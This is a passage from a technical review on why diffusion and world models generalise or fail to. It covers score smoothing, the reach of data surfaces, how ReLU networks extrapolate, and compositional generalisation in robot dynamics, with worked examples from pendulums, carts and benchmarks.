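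Smoothing preserves constraints in the data whether they come from physics or from the policy that collected the data. If that policy always chose a = −0.5s, the records would satisfy this equation as well as the dynamics, so they would lie on a smaller subspace. Smoothing would then produce new states, but only with the actions that the policy would have taken in them.

### New samples stay between the records

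Let x be the position along the subspace, measured so that the two records lie at −1 and +1. Chen shows that the exact score at low noise is approximately (sgn(x) − x)/σ², where sgn(x) is −1 for negative x and +1 for positive x. This score moves every sample to the record on its side of 0.

Averaging this over a Gaussian window of width w replaces the sign function with a smooth curve and gives (erf(x/(√2 w)) − x)/σ², where erf is the error function. Samples come to rest where this is zero and pulls them back from both sides. The condition for a zero is

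x = erf(x/(√2 w))

The error function lies strictly between −1 and 1, so every solution does too. Beyond +1, the smoothed score is negative and pushes the sample back.

| Window width w | Resting points of the samples |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | −1.00 and 1.00 |
| 0.5 | −0.94 and 0.94 |
| 0.7 | −0.64 and 0.64 |
| 1.0 | 0 |

With a fixed window, samples therefore pile up at one or two points, which are new but not very diverse. Chen gets a continuous spread by shrinking the smoothing along with the noise, so that the score is smoothed everywhere except within κσ of each record, for some constant κ. For κ = 1, with smoothing starting at σ = 0.5, about 16% of the samples spread over the whole stretch between the records, and the other 84% still end on a record.

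A similar limit holds in any number of dimensions. The exact denoiser returns a weighted average of records, so its output always lies in their convex hull, as does the average of its outputs over a window. Each sampling step moves the sample part of the way towards the denoiser's output. By σ = 0, none of the starting noise is left, so the finished sample also lies in the hull.

This prevents out-of-range transitions but allows some new combinations of state and action. For the cart with s' = s + a, the midpoint of the records (4.6, 0.2, 4.8) and (5.2, −0.4, 4.8) is (4.9, −0.1, 4.8), which is correct even though the controller never pushed left from below 5.

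The limit also means that score smoothing can't fully explain why samples look new in high dimensions. Balestriero and colleagues found with images of digits that even ordinary test data can lie outside the hull of the training set in 30 dimensions. If many of SynthER's transitions lie outside the hull of its 45,000 records, the network must do more than average the exact score over a window. A linear program can check whether each transition lies outside the hull.

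### Curved relations and reach

A walking robot's dynamics are nonlinear, so its transition relation is a curved surface. The exact result then becomes approximate, and its accuracy depends on the surface's reach τ, which is the largest distance from the surface within which every point has a single nearest point on it. A sphere's reach is its radius, because the centre is equally close to every point on the sphere. A flat subspace has infinite reach.

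Farghly and colleagues compare ordinary smoothing with an ideal version that moves probability only along the surface. For an m-dimensional surface, they bound the Rényi divergence between the two resulting distributions, a measure of how much they differ. Up to logarithmic factors, the bound is

(K/τ) × max{m + 1, (c²N)^(−1/m)/ε}

K is how much the window typically changes the distance from the surface. N is the number of records, c is the lowest data density on the surface, and ε is roughly half the variance of the noise left when sampling stops. The approximation is good if the window is narrow compared with the reach and there are enough records.

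For a Gaussian window of width w and the walker's 17 off-relation directions, K is about 4.1w. With m = 23, the first term in the maximum makes the bound roughly 99w/τ, which is below 1 only if w is less than about a hundredth of the reach. The number of records the theorem requires also grows like τ^(−2m). If the reach were 0.5, this would be 2⁴⁶, or about 70 trillion, and even for a ten-dimensional surface it would be about a million. The constant c is also tiny for a dataset with only a few examples of some kinds of fall. The theorem therefore shows how smoothing can follow a curved surface but gives no guarantee for datasets like the walker's.

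Chen trained a two-layer network on points spaced evenly around a circle, and the samples formed a polygon with nearly straight edges between neighbouring points. For a smooth one-dimensional relation s' = f(s), samples on such an edge have a dynamics error, before squaring, of at most h²/8 times the largest second derivative of f, where h is the spacing of the recorded states. Halving the spacing cuts this bound to a quarter. For s' = sin(s), the bound is 0.125 at a spacing of 1 and 0.005 at a spacing of 0.2.

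Farghly and colleagues' results on images depend on how the images are represented. They took 100 pictures of the digit 4, compressed to 32 numbers each, and increased the smoothing step by step. With kernel density estimation, the samples moved away from real 4s as fast as from the training pictures. With score smoothing, some samples came closer to 4s outside the training set than to any inside it. When they worked directly with the pixels of synthetic images, score smoothing had a slight advantage over kernel density estimation.

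Zhou and colleagues found a similar dependence when they increased the smoothing on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The standard model had a Fréchet inception distance (FID) of 6.5. FID compares generated images with real ones, and lower scores are better. Strong smoothing over each image's 100 nearest neighbours in pixel space raised the FID to 50.8. When they chose the neighbours using an image classifier's features instead, the same amount of smoothing gave 8.0. They attribute the difference to the lower curvature of the feature space. For transitions, this suggests that the choice of state coordinates affects how closely a diffusion model's samples follow the dynamics.

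### Contacts make corners

Suppose a wall stands at position 10 on the cart's track, so that s' = min(s + a, 10). The relation now consists of two flat pieces that meet at an angle. Some points on the inner side of this edge are equally close to both pieces, and such points exist arbitrarily close to the edge. The reach is therefore zero, so the theorem does not apply.

Some samples near the wall are only slightly wrong. With a = 1, the cart moves from 8.5 to 9.5 and from 9.5 to 10. A sample halfway between these two transitions starts at 9 and ends at 9.75, but the cart would reach 10, so the error is 0.25. If the recorded transitions start at 8.75 and 9.25 instead, the error is 0.125. Adding data still reduces the errors, but halving the spacing only halves them.

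A robot's foot hitting the floor creates a similar corner. If the simulator models contacts as slightly soft, the corner is rounded and the reach is positive but very small. A hard impact can also make the velocities jump, which splits the relation into separate sheets, and a sample between two sheets does not satisfy the relation. Diffusion models should therefore fill gaps well in the smooth parts of a gait and less well around footfalls.

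*Manifold Generalization Provably Proceeds Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Shen, Hsieh and He, 2026) also needs a positive lower limit on the reach. It cites an earlier result that the statistical problem of locating a surface is ill-posed if the surface's reach can be arbitrarily close to zero.

### With sparse data, smoothing chooses the surface

So far, the records lay on a known surface and the question was whether samples stay on it. With few records, many surfaces pass through or near them, and the smoothing determines which one the samples fill in. Farghly and colleagues illustrate this with points on a wavy circle. A narrow smoothing window preserves the waves, a wider one produces a plain circle, and a very wide one collapses everything to the centre. Changing the directions in which the window extends can also change the dimension of the filled-in surface or split it into pieces.

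Farghly and colleagues extend their theorem to any candidate surface near the data. The bound contains one term that grows with the surface's curvature and another that grows with its distance from the records. With little smoothing, the distance term dominates, so the bound favours surfaces close to the records. As the smoothing window widens, the bound increasingly favours flatter surfaces. This agrees with the wavy circle example, but they note that they have no matching lower bound, so the argument doesn't prove which surface a model will learn.

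A model fills a wide gap between recorded transitions correctly only if the true dynamics there are about as simple as the smooth surface it fits. If a robot's toe briefly touches the floor between two recorded states, the model may generate transitions that leave out the contact.

The walker's short time step keeps transitions close to the flat subspace s' = s. A model biased toward flat surfaces will therefore get most of s' right, though it might smooth away details of the change from s to s'.

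### Do trained networks really smooth the score?

A window average is only a stand-in for a network, but Chen gives a reason why simple networks should behave similarly. For a two-layer network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, penalising large weights is essentially equivalent to penalising the total bending of the fitted function, ∫|f''(x)|dx. A straight line has no bending, so the network can fit the perpendicular part of the score exactly without penalty. The abrupt switch between records incurs a large penalty, so the network rounds it off. Chen proves that for small noise and a small permitted error ε in the fit, his smoothed score has at most 1 + 8√ε times the least possible bending.

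The experiments cover slightly harder cases. With four points on a line in the plane, the network's samples collapsed onto the line about as fast as samples generated with the exact score, but they spread out along it. Networks trained without a weight penalty also interpolated, on the circle and on a curved two-dimensional surface in a space of up to 20 dimensions. These networks were fully connected, like SynthER's, but much smaller.

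In *Diffusion Model's Generalization Can Be Characterized by Inductive Biases*, He, Qiu and Tao (2026) don't assume any smoothing window. They define a ridge of the noisy data density, which is roughly the line or surface where the density is higher than at points to either side. For four records at the corners of a square, the generated samples gathered along its edges. They split the network's training error into a component perpendicular to the ridge, which determines how far samples end up from it, and a component along the ridge, which determines how far they spread.

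For two records in the plane, they work out the error along the line between the records and the error perpendicular to it, using a network with random, fixed hidden units and trainable output weights. The network's limited size always causes some error along the line but none perpendicular to it. Perpendicular error can come only from unfinished training, and it may fade slowly if the starting point is unlucky. So an undertrained model could break the dynamics even where a fully trained one of the same size would not.

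They also trained a fully connected network on images of the digits 4 and 8, each compressed to 32 numbers. Averaged over 200 sampling runs, the distance to the ridge fell and then levelled off at a small value. This setting is close to SynthER's in dimension and network type. However, the ridge depends only on the training data, so a sample can lie exactly on it and still have the wrong next state.

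Shen and colleagues show that a model with a rough score can locate the data surface using far less data than it would need to learn how the data are distributed over it. If the surface has k dimensions and β continuous derivatives, the error in its estimated position shrinks like N^(−β/k), where N is the number of records, while the gaps between records shrink only like N^(−1/k). For k = 23, β = 8 and 45,000 records, these expressions are 0.024 and 0.63. The actual error and gap width also depend on unknown constants, but the contrast shows how a model could be accurate in gaps much wider than its error. The proof assumes a closed, smooth surface on which the data are nowhere very sparse, and contacts violate the smoothness assumption.

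### Other explanations of generalisation in diffusion models

Farghly and colleagues acknowledge that smoothing alone may not explain why diffusion models generalise. Real images lie on highly curved surfaces, yet the models generalise from fairly few images, which suggests that other features of the networks matter too. Researchers have proposed several other explanations, mostly for images, and some could not apply to a multilayer perceptron with 42 input numbers.

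In Kamb and Ganguli's theory, a convolutional network cannot compute the exact score because each output pixel depends only on a small neighbourhood and the network treats every location in the same way. Each patch of the image instead moves towards some patch in the training data, and the result is a mosaic of patches from many images. The theory predicts individual outputs of trained convolutional networks with a median r² of about 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect prediction.

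A perceptron has neither property. Every unit in its first layer receives all 42 numbers, and torso height and ankle speed are not interchangeable as two image locations are. Mosaics would also preserve dynamics poorly, since a network that processed s and s' as separate patches could combine the state of one record with the next state of another. Kamb and Ganguli attribute images with the wrong number of limbs to too much locality late in sampling. The theory may be more relevant to generators that apply convolutions along a whole trajectory, where a patch is a short stretch of time.

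Training time is a much better candidate. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained networks on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale portraits. For a network with 4 million parameters, image quality levelled off after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the number of portraits. The network began copying only after about 300 steps for each portrait in the dataset, so larger datasets left more time in which it produced good new images. The delay remained when every step used the whole dataset, so it wasn't just because each portrait came up less often in training.

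They attribute this to networks learning the smooth part of a function before its sharp details. The smooth part of the exact score is close to the score of the true distribution, while the sharp details belong to the particular training set. Bonnaire and colleagues derive the same behaviour mathematically for a network with random features and no convolutions, so the effect is not specific to images. SynthER trained for 100,000 steps on about 45,000 transitions, or roughly two steps per transition. The ratio of 300 may not hold for another network and batch size, but SynthER probably stopped long before it could memorise its data. This account gives a reason why the score stays smooth, and the score-smoothing theory of Farghly and colleagues explains how a smooth score affects the samples.

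Two denoisers trained on non-overlapping sets of images learn nearly the same score once the sets are large enough, so the result depends little on the particular images. Shen and colleagues mention one possible explanation, that the networks represent images using wave-like patterns that adapt to the shapes in them. It is unclear what would correspond to these patterns in a list of joint angles and velocities. The experiment would be easy to repeat with transitions by training two generators on separate halves of the data, giving both the same starting noise, and comparing the results.

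In *Understanding Generalizability of Diffusion Models Requires Rethinking the Hidden Gaussian Structure*, Li, Dai and Qu (2024) offer an explanation that would apply directly to state vectors. They approximated trained denoisers with linear functions and found that these functions were close to the best denoisers for a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the training data.

For linear dynamics, such a Gaussian preserves the relation exactly, because the data have no variance in directions that would violate it. Unlike score smoothing, it also extends past the records. In the example with s' = 0.9s, the fitted Gaussian has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in s, so 32% of its samples have s below −1 or above 1, all with the correct next state. For nonlinear dynamics, it would retain only the best linear fit of s' to s and a, so the predicted changes would be wrong wherever that fit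 is poor. If SynthER worked mainly this way, many of its samples should lie outside the convex hull of the records, and their errors should be large compared with the change in a single step.

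## What networks predict outside the range of their data

Score smoothing keeps a diffusion model's samples between the recorded transitions, so it cannot explain correct transitions outside their range. The records don't determine what happens outside that range, so a network's predictions there come from its architecture and training, or from built-in physics.

Take a pendulum with a rigid rod one metre long, and let θ be its angle in radians from hanging straight down. Gravity gives it an angular acceleration of −9.81 sin θ. Suppose the recorded swings stay within 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) of the vertical.

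### Many functions fit the same records

The same pendulum with a wall at 1 radian would have produced identical records, so no learning method could determine from them whether there is a wall. More generally, the sum of the true dynamics and any function that is zero within the recorded range also fits the data perfectly.

A smooth function can also fit the recorded data closely and be wrong outside its range. The cubic −9.81(θ − θ³/6) differs from the true acceleration by less than 0.003 throughout the recorded range, a difference that a little measurement noise would hide. But when the pendulum is balanced upright, at θ = π, the true acceleration is zero and the cubic gives 19.9.

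### A bound from smoothness

One can limit the error by assuming that neither the true dynamics nor the model changes too quickly. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the distance between two inputs. Let f be the true function, g the model and x₀ a recorded input. The triangle inequality gives

‖g(x) − f(x)‖ ≤ ‖g(x) − g(x₀)‖ + ‖g(x₀) − f(x₀)‖ + ‖f(x₀) − f(x)‖

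The first term on the right is at most L_model ‖x − x₀‖ and the last is at most L_f ‖x − x₀‖, so

error(x) ≤ error(x₀) + (L_f + L_model) ‖x − x₀‖

For the pendulum, L_f is 9.81, and a model that fits the records well will have about the same slope near θ = 0, so the error bound increases by about 19.6 for every radian from the nearest record. If the records are 0.02 radians apart, every angle between them is within 0.01 of a record and the error is at most about 0.2. At θ = 2 the bound is 29.4, more than three times the true acceleration.

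The bound also needs a value for L_f, which can't be determined from the data. The steepest slope between recorded points is only a lower limit on L_f, and in the example with the wall, it would not reflect the wall's effect at all.

Contacts make the bound useless. Suppose a cart bounces off a wall with its speed v unchanged. Two starting positions can be arbitrarily close, yet the cart reaches the wall within the time step from only one of them. Its next velocity is −v from that position and v from the other, so no finite L_f exists. Simulators that treat contacts as slightly soft have a finite but very large L_f. Suppose a foot landing at 1 metre per second keeps its speed from one starting height and loses it from another a millimetre lower. L_f is then at least 1,000 per second, and a centimetre from the nearest record the bound is at least 10 metres per second, ten times the landing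 speed. A single constant for the whole state space must be this large even when the robot is in mid-air. Local constants would be smaller, but to use one you have to know that no contact lies between x₀ and x.

### Straight lines

A large network could in principle predict almost anything outside its data, but gradient descent favours some continuations over others. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that the predictions of a multilayer perceptron with ReLU units approach a straight line along any direction from the origin, and that the error in the slope shrinks like 1/t with distance t. The slope depends on the training data and on the direction.

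The proof covers two-layer networks trained with squared loss in the neural tangent kernel regime, an idealisation in which the network is infinitely wide and gradient descent takes infinitesimal steps. The experiments used ordinary networks of several depths and widths. Straight lines fitted to the predictions outside the data always had an R² above 0.99. Any ReLU network has finitely many linear pieces, so it must eventually become linear. The new finding was that this happens almost immediately outside the range of the data.

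The theorem doesn't determine which line the pendulum model will follow, but the tangent at the edge of the data is a reasonable guess. It gives an acceleration of −4.70 − 8.61(θ − 0.5). At θ = 0.6 this is wrong by only 0.025, so a model can still be accurate slightly outside the range of its data. At θ = 2 the tangent gives −17.6, but the true value is −8.9. Over one step of 0.05 seconds, that error of 8.7 makes the predicted velocity wrong by 0.43 radians per second. The true velocity changes by 0.45 in that step, so the model is barely more accurate than one that predicts no change in velocity.

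Xu and colleagues found that ReLU networks failed on quadratic, cosine and square-root targets outside the training range, but usually succeeded on linear ones. Their guarantee for linear targets holds if the training distribution surrounds the origin in every direction. Errors on these targets were much larger when one input was constant in training or had only one sign. Recorded transitions can violate this condition. If a controller always chooses a = −0.5s, the pairs (s, a) lie on a single line, and a network could get the effect of other actions wrong even if the dynamics are linear.

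### Drift towards a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs became less like the training data, predictions moved towards the constant that would minimize training loss if the network ignored its input. For squared error, this constant is the average of the training targets.

The experiments covered convolutional networks and transformers on eight image and text datasets, with three loss functions. A test set counted as more unfamiliar the better a simple classifier could tell it apart from the training data. The more unfamiliar the test set, the closer the networks' predictions generally were to a constant value.

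One proposed explanation is that the weight matrices respond mainly to the few directions in which the training features vary. Features of unfamiliar inputs overlap less with those directions, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer until the bias terms dominate the output. In the trained networks, the biases alone produced roughly the best constant prediction. The accompanying theory covers only a simplified case, binary classification with deep ReLU networks.

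Predictions sometimes moved away from the constant instead. This happened with adversarial images, and with speckled noise on photographs given to a network that estimated people's ages. Kang and colleagues suspect that this network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. They say they can't yet specify when predictions will drift toward the constant.

The two patterns probably arise because the inputs depart from the training data in different ways. Xu and colleagues' theorem covers inputs that grow larger and larger, which makes the signals in the network grow too. Kang and colleagues mostly used images with unfamiliar content or style, whose pixel values stay in the usual range. A walker moving at twice the highest recorded speed is more like the first case. But neither result comes from a network trained on robot transitions.

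If a forward model's predictions drifted to a constant, that constant would depend on the model's target. A model that predicts the next state s' would drift towards the average recorded state, while one that predicts the change from s to s' would drift towards the average change. For the pendulum, the average acceleration over symmetric swings is zero.

| Angle | True acceleration | Straight line | Constant | Bound on the error |
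|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −8.3 | −9.0 | 0 | 9.8 |
| 2 | −8.9 | −17.6 | 0 | 29.4 |
| π | 0 | −27.4 | 0 | 51.8 |

At 2 radians, the linear extrapolation makes gravity almost twice as strong as it should be, and the constant extrapolation removes it. The constant extrapolation is correct at the top only by coincidence, because gravity exerts no torque there.

### Large shocks in simulated economies

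*DSGE as a Structured World Model* (Wenli Xu, 2026) is an economics benchmark that measures such errors on a larger scale. It uses dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, which are systems of equations for how households, firms and governments respond to shocks such as a jump in productivity. The training and test data come from the same equations but from different regions of the state space. A network predicts the variables' next values from their current values and the next shock. Errors are in units of each variable's standard deviation in the training data.

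The main experiment used an economy with 11 variables. All the networks were accurate under ordinary shocks, with errors between 0.004 and 0.08. They were then tested on shocks five times larger. The networks included three sequence models: an LSTM (a recurrent network), a transformer, and NextLat, a transformer that also learns to predict its own next internal state. The table gives their errors under the large shocks, both for this economy and for a 230-variable European Central Bank model.

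| Model | 11 variables | 11 variables, wider training data | 230 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.86 |
| LSTM | 3.44 | 1.40 | 3.38 |
| Transformer | 3.82 | 1.50 | 3.53 |
| NextLat | 3.31 | 2.00 | 3.48 |

The increase is given as up to about 40 times in the abstract but as two orders of magnitude in the main text. Either way, the sequence models did far worse than the perceptron. Wenli Xu attributes this to their flexibility. But the 230-variable economy is linear, so curvature in the true dynamics can't have caused their failure there.

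Another possible reason is that the sequence models' outputs stop growing. With shocks five times larger, the variables of a linear economy spread out about five times as much. If the error is an average over variables, a model that always predicted the training mean would score roughly 5, and one whose outputs stopped at two standard deviations from the mean would score about 3.6. The sequence models score close to 3.6. An LSTM's internal units can't leave the interval from −1 to 1, and transformers usually rescale their internal vectors to a fixed size, so both could have such a limit on their outputs. A perceptron with ReLU units has no such limit. If this is right, the result has little bearing on SynthER, whose denoiser is a perceptron, and more on generators built on transformers, such as MTDiff-s.

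The sequence models made smaller errors when trained on the same number of examples covering a wider range of states. The DSGE equations generated these examples with shocks of up to five times the usual size, so the test states now lay inside the training range. Wenli Xu says this doesn't show the networks extrapolating.

A further test changed a government or central-bank policy, which alters the equations as well as the states. Errors were still only 0.16 to 0.28 in the three economies where the new policy kept the variables within the range of the training data. In the four where it moved them outside that range, errors ran from 0.7 to 18.9. Linear regression had the largest error, so it is not a safe default either.

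The networks shared a modest amount of tuning, and the benchmark did not fully explore common remedies such as adding noise to inputs or averaging several networks. Wenli Xu therefore presents the failures as the behaviour of standard learners, not as a proven limit. The results also cover only single-step predictions, with every variable visible to the network.

### When the unseen region behaves differently

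Some systems settle into different long-run behaviour depending on where they start. A marble in a tray with two hollows ends up in one or the other, and all the starting states that lead to the same hollow form its basin of attraction. If every recording comes from one basin, the data contain no information about whether another hollow exists or what it looks like.

Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, formalise this problem. They treat each basin as a separate domain and prove that deep learning methods without suitable built-in structure generally can't learn a model that is right in unseen basins. They assume a class of models flexible enough to fit the recorded basins while differing elsewhere, which generalises the example of the pendulum's wall.

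They also explain why mean squared error is a poor test of such models. In a chaotic system, a tiny difference in the starting state makes even a perfect model drift away from the recorded path. The average error can also be small when the model misses a basin. One of their alternatives is the share of starting states from which the model settles into the wrong kind of long-run behaviour. A model that is right everywhere except in a basin filling 40% of the tested space would score 0.4.

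This is a stricter standard than agreement over one step. If the marble starts near the ridge between the hollows, a small velocity error can send it into the wrong hollow. Such a transition would still be accurate by the dynamics error that Lu and colleagues measured for SynthER.

### Building in what the data leave open

Extrapolation improves when the designer builds known structure of the dynamics into the model. For the pendulum, it's enough to give the network sin θ as its input instead of θ. The acceleration is then a linear function of the input, with data on both sides of zero, so continuing in a straight line beyond the data gives the correct acceleration at every angle.

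Xu and colleagues trained a network to predict the motion of bodies under gravity from their masses, positions and velocities. It extrapolated poorly to unseen masses and distances. They then added an input for each pair of bodies, mass times displacement divided by distance cubed. This added no information, since it was computed from the original inputs, but it left the network only linear functions to learn, and errors outside the training range fell. The change helped much less inside that range, so testing only there would have understated its value.

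Even when the true relationship is linear, a network can extrapolate with the wrong slope. *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (Trede, Doll and colleagues, 2026) studies models that must predict how a system behaves at new values of a control parameter p, such as the strength of heating in a fluid. In many physical systems, the matrix of derivatives has the form J₀ + pJ₁, where J₁ has few non-zero entries. In the Lorenz equations, a three-variable model of convection, the heating parameter affects one of the matrix's nine entries.

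A network usually lets all the entries vary with p, and finite training data don't determine the unneeded ones. Small errors in these entries grow in proportion to p outside the training range, and the model may eventually show a tipping point that the real system doesn't have. Trede and colleagues add a penalty that pushes unneeded entries towards zero. They also use separate parameters for where an equilibrium lies and for how the system moves around it. They report that the model with these changes predicts accurately across real tipping points without any data from the other side.

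This problem is harder for video models, because they must also infer positions and speeds from pixels. In *Learning How the World Evolves*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) used PhyWorld, a simulator of moving balls from a 2025 study of whether video generators learn physical laws. According to them, the 2025 study found that video diffusion models reproduce the closest training example when the motion is unfamiliar, and that using larger models or more data does not fix this.

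Their alternative, latent dynamics reasoning (LDR), turns each frame into a short list of coordinates s. It then predicts the next frame's coordinates as follows.

1. Take the differences between the first three frames to get two velocities, and the difference between those to get an acceleration.

2. Let a small network predict how much the acceleration changes, and add this to the acceleration.

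3. Add the acceleration to the velocity and the velocity to the position. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each later frame.

If a ball is at 0, 0.6 and 1.2 in the first three frames, its velocity is 0.6 per frame and its acceleration is zero. If the acceleration doesn't change, the next position is 1.8, whether or not any ball in the training data moved that fast.

Li and colleagues trained on balls with speeds from 1 to 4 and tested on speeds from 0.05 to 6 and a wider range of sizes. LDR had 4 million parameters, and the baseline, a video diffusion transformer, had 106 million. Each model received three frames and predicted the next 29. The world was about 10 units across, and the table gives the average position error when they trained a separate model for each task.

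| Task | Baseline, familiar | Baseline, unfamiliar | LDR, familiar | LDR, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.081 | 0.705 | 0.044 | 0.046 |
| Thrown ball | 0.076 | 0.459 | 0.031 | 0.040 |
| Growing or shrinking ball | 0.067 | 0.246 | 0.040 | 0.046 |
| Bouncing ball | 0.064 | 0.243 | 0.057 | 0.075 |
| Two balls, after colliding | 0.070 | 0.333 | 0.063 | 0.104 |

On unfamiliar motion, the baseline's error rose by an average of 0.300 across the tasks, about 24 times LDR's average rise of 0.013. When one model had to learn all five tasks, the ratio was 28 at a resolution of 256 by 256 pixels but only 5 at 128 by 128.

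In the first three tasks, the network has little to learn. A ball at constant velocity has no acceleration, and a thrown ball has constant acceleration from gravity, so the network's correct output is close to zero at any speed. The fixed arithmetic in step 3 does the extrapolating, though Li and colleagues describe this as extrapolating learned dynamics. When they replaced that arithmetic with a network that predicted the change in the coordinates directly, the average rise in error was 0.168.

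Collisions are harder for the learned part, because the acceleration changes abruptly and the network has to predict by how much. LDR's error after collisions was 65% higher on unfamiliar motion than on familiar motion, compared with 5% for constant velocity. The baseline's error after collisions grew almost fivefold. All these figures come from a single training run per model, on one or two simulated balls.

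## When learned dynamics carry over to new combinations

A state-action pair can be new as a whole even when every part of it that affects the next state is familiar. Suppose two carts run on parallel tracks, each 10 metres long. An action shifts the first cart's position x by a and the second cart's position y by b, so x' = x + a and y' = y + b. The controller that collected the data always kept the carts within a metre of each other. A state-action pair with x = 2 and y = 8 is therefore at least 3.5 metres from every recorded pair, but the data contain many shifts of the first cart from positions near 2 and of the second from positions near 8.

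A model that predicts x' from x and a, and y' from y and b, can treat the new pair as two familiar problems. A network that receives all four numbers might do the same, but might also use x as a partial substitute for y, since the two were nearly equal in the data. For example, the rule y' = (x + y)/2 + b is never wrong by more than half a metre on the recorded data, but it is wrong by three metres for the new pair.

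### A condition on each part's inputs

Nam and colleagues give a general condition under which new combinations cause no extra error. They divide the state into parts z₁, z₂ and so on, such as the positions of different objects. The next value of part k depends on a short list u_k of state and action coordinates. The rule T that connects them can differ between regimes r, such as free motion, contact and grasping:

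z_k' = T_{k,r}(u_k)

Let C be the support of complete state-action combinations and U_{k,r} the support of u_k in regime r. The favourable case is

C_test ⊄ C_train, while U_{k,r,test} ⊆ U_{k,r,train} for every k and r

The test then includes complete combinations that never occur in training, but no part of the state has unfamiliar inputs of its own.

Their Proposition 1 bounds the error in this case. It assumes that the dynamics are the same in training and testing, and that the model uses the correct inputs for each part and recognises the regime. Let ε_{k,r} be the model's largest error on part k anywhere in U_{k,r,train}. Then for every test combination

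‖T̂(z, a) − T(z, a)‖ ≤ √(Σₖ ε²_{k,r})

The bound holds because each u_k lies in its training support, so the error on part k is at most ε_{k,r}, and the squared errors on the parts sum to the squared total error. If the model's largest errors are 0.03 metres for the first cart and 0.04 metres for the second, the total error is at most 0.05 metres for every pairing of familiar inputs, including x = 2 and y = 8. This bound doesn't depend on distance from the data, unlike the smoothness bound for the pendulum, which grew with that distance.

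The proposition assumes that the model already has the right decomposition, which is the hardest part. Nam and colleagues present the proposition as an illustrative sufficient condition and don't claim that training on recorded transitions will find that decomposition.

Whether the condition holds also depends on how the objects are connected. Suppose a spring joins the carts, so that x' = x + a + 0.1(y − x). The first cart's next position now depends on the gap y − x, which never exceeded 1 in the data but is 6 in the new pair. The condition therefore fails, even though the pair is as far from the data as before.

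Contact usually adds inputs. With 10 possible values per coordinate, a part with two inputs has 100 combinations to cover, and a part with four has 10,000. Each of the walker's joint angles changes in one step by roughly its angular velocity times 0.008 seconds, so its next value depends on few inputs. The velocities are much harder because the body parts are linked, so a torque at one joint affects the motion of the others. The condition therefore covers only part of the walker's state well.

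### Models that ignore the action

If the controller always chooses a = −0.5s, the data don't determine what the action does. For a single cart, both s' = s + a and s' = 0.5s fit every recorded transition. From s = 4, an action of +1 moves the cart to 5, but a model that learned s' = 0.5s predicts 2, because the controller's action of −2 would have taken it there.

Nam and colleagues describe the general form of this failure. If the policy chooses actions at random with probabilities π(a|s), a model that ignores the action can at best learn the average outcome

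T^π(s'|s) = ∫ T(s'|s, a) π(a|s) da

A model that ignores the action and predicts the average outcome in each state fits the recorded outcomes more closely when the actions in that state vary less. If the policy and the dynamics are both deterministic, it fits them perfectly. But the model can't be right about new combinations of state and action if different actions have different effects.

To look for this failure, they tested LeWorldModel. It is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which means that it encodes each image as a list of numbers and predicts the next list instead of the next image. For each recorded state s with action a, they replaced a with each action a' from a fixed set and measured the average change in the model's internal representation φ:

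S(s) = average over a' of ‖φ(s, a) − φ(s, a')‖

For tasks with two-dimensional actions, the set of actions was a three-by-three grid. In Push-T, for example, each component was −0.25, 0 or 0.25. The model responded less to the action in states where the experts' goal strongly constrained what they did, such as positions where experts head for a narrow passage, approach a block or carry a peg to its slot.

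This is consistent with the model partly predicting the experts' usual outcome, but doesn't prove it. Nam and colleagues note that a low score doesn't always mean a wrong prediction. Near a wall, for instance, several actions may have almost the same effect, so a correct model would also respond less there. Dividing the score by the true change in the next state would separate these explanations.

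### New goals in familiar surroundings

AnyGoal tests how well models predict when the goal changes but the physics does not. Nam and colleagues trained models on four existing tasks and tested them on eight variants, with 400 episodes each.

| Training task | Variant without object contact | Variants with contact |
|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom: go through a gap to a target | TR-Route: follow a triangular route | none |
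| Push-T: push a T-shaped block to a target | Avoid-T: reach a corner without touching the block | Stack-T: place the block on the target, turned the opposite way; Antigoal: push it away from the target |
| Insert-Peg: put a peg into a slot | Avoid-Peg: move around the box without touching the peg | Extract-Peg: pull the peg out and put it elsewhere |
| Cube: pick up and move a cube | Cube-Hop: move and turn the gripper without the cube | Cube-Diagonal: grip the cube by opposite edges |

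They checked each factor, such as the agent's position or the block's angle, in three ways. At least 99% of the test values had to lie within the training range, a check they skipped for angles that wrap around. At least 95% had to be no further from the training mean, relative to the spread of the data, than the 99th percentile of training values. At least 95% also had to have a density above the 1% threshold. All eight variants passed. To measure how unusual the complete combinations were, they used a separate density estimate over all the state and action coordinates together (up to 33).

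Passing these checks doesn't show that the condition in Proposition 1 holds. Cube-Diagonal passed them even though it involves gripping a cube by its edges, a kind of contact missing from the training data.

Nam and colleagues gave three of the models the true state to separate errors in dynamics from errors in reading images. Two are transformers, one that uses the action to adjust its internal activations (AdaLN) and one that attaches the action to its input (concatenated). The third, Toy-DriftWorld, is a small generative model. The table gives each model's mean squared error after five simulator steps, divided by its error on the training task. The last column gives the success rate of a planner using the AdaLN model, first on the training task and then on the variant.

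| Variant | Contact | AdaLN | Concatenated | Toy-DriftWorld | Planning success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TR-Route | no | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.01 | 100% → 100% |
| Avoid-T | no | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 93% → 100% |
| Avoid-Peg | no | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.08 | 74% → 92% |
| Cube-Hop | no | 14 | 30 | 0.06 | 30% → 95% |
| Stack-T | yes | 476 | 116 | 70 | 93% → 71% |
| Antigoal | yes | 52 | 13 | 20 | 93% → 81% |
| Extract-Peg | yes | 54 | 20 | 3.6 | 74% → 17% |
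| Cube-Diagonal | yes | 940 | 1,026 | 0.6 | 30% → 19% |

In the variants with contact, errors grew at least tenfold in ten of twelve cases. Without contact, they stayed below 1.5 times the original error except on Cube-Hop, where the two transformers did much worse.

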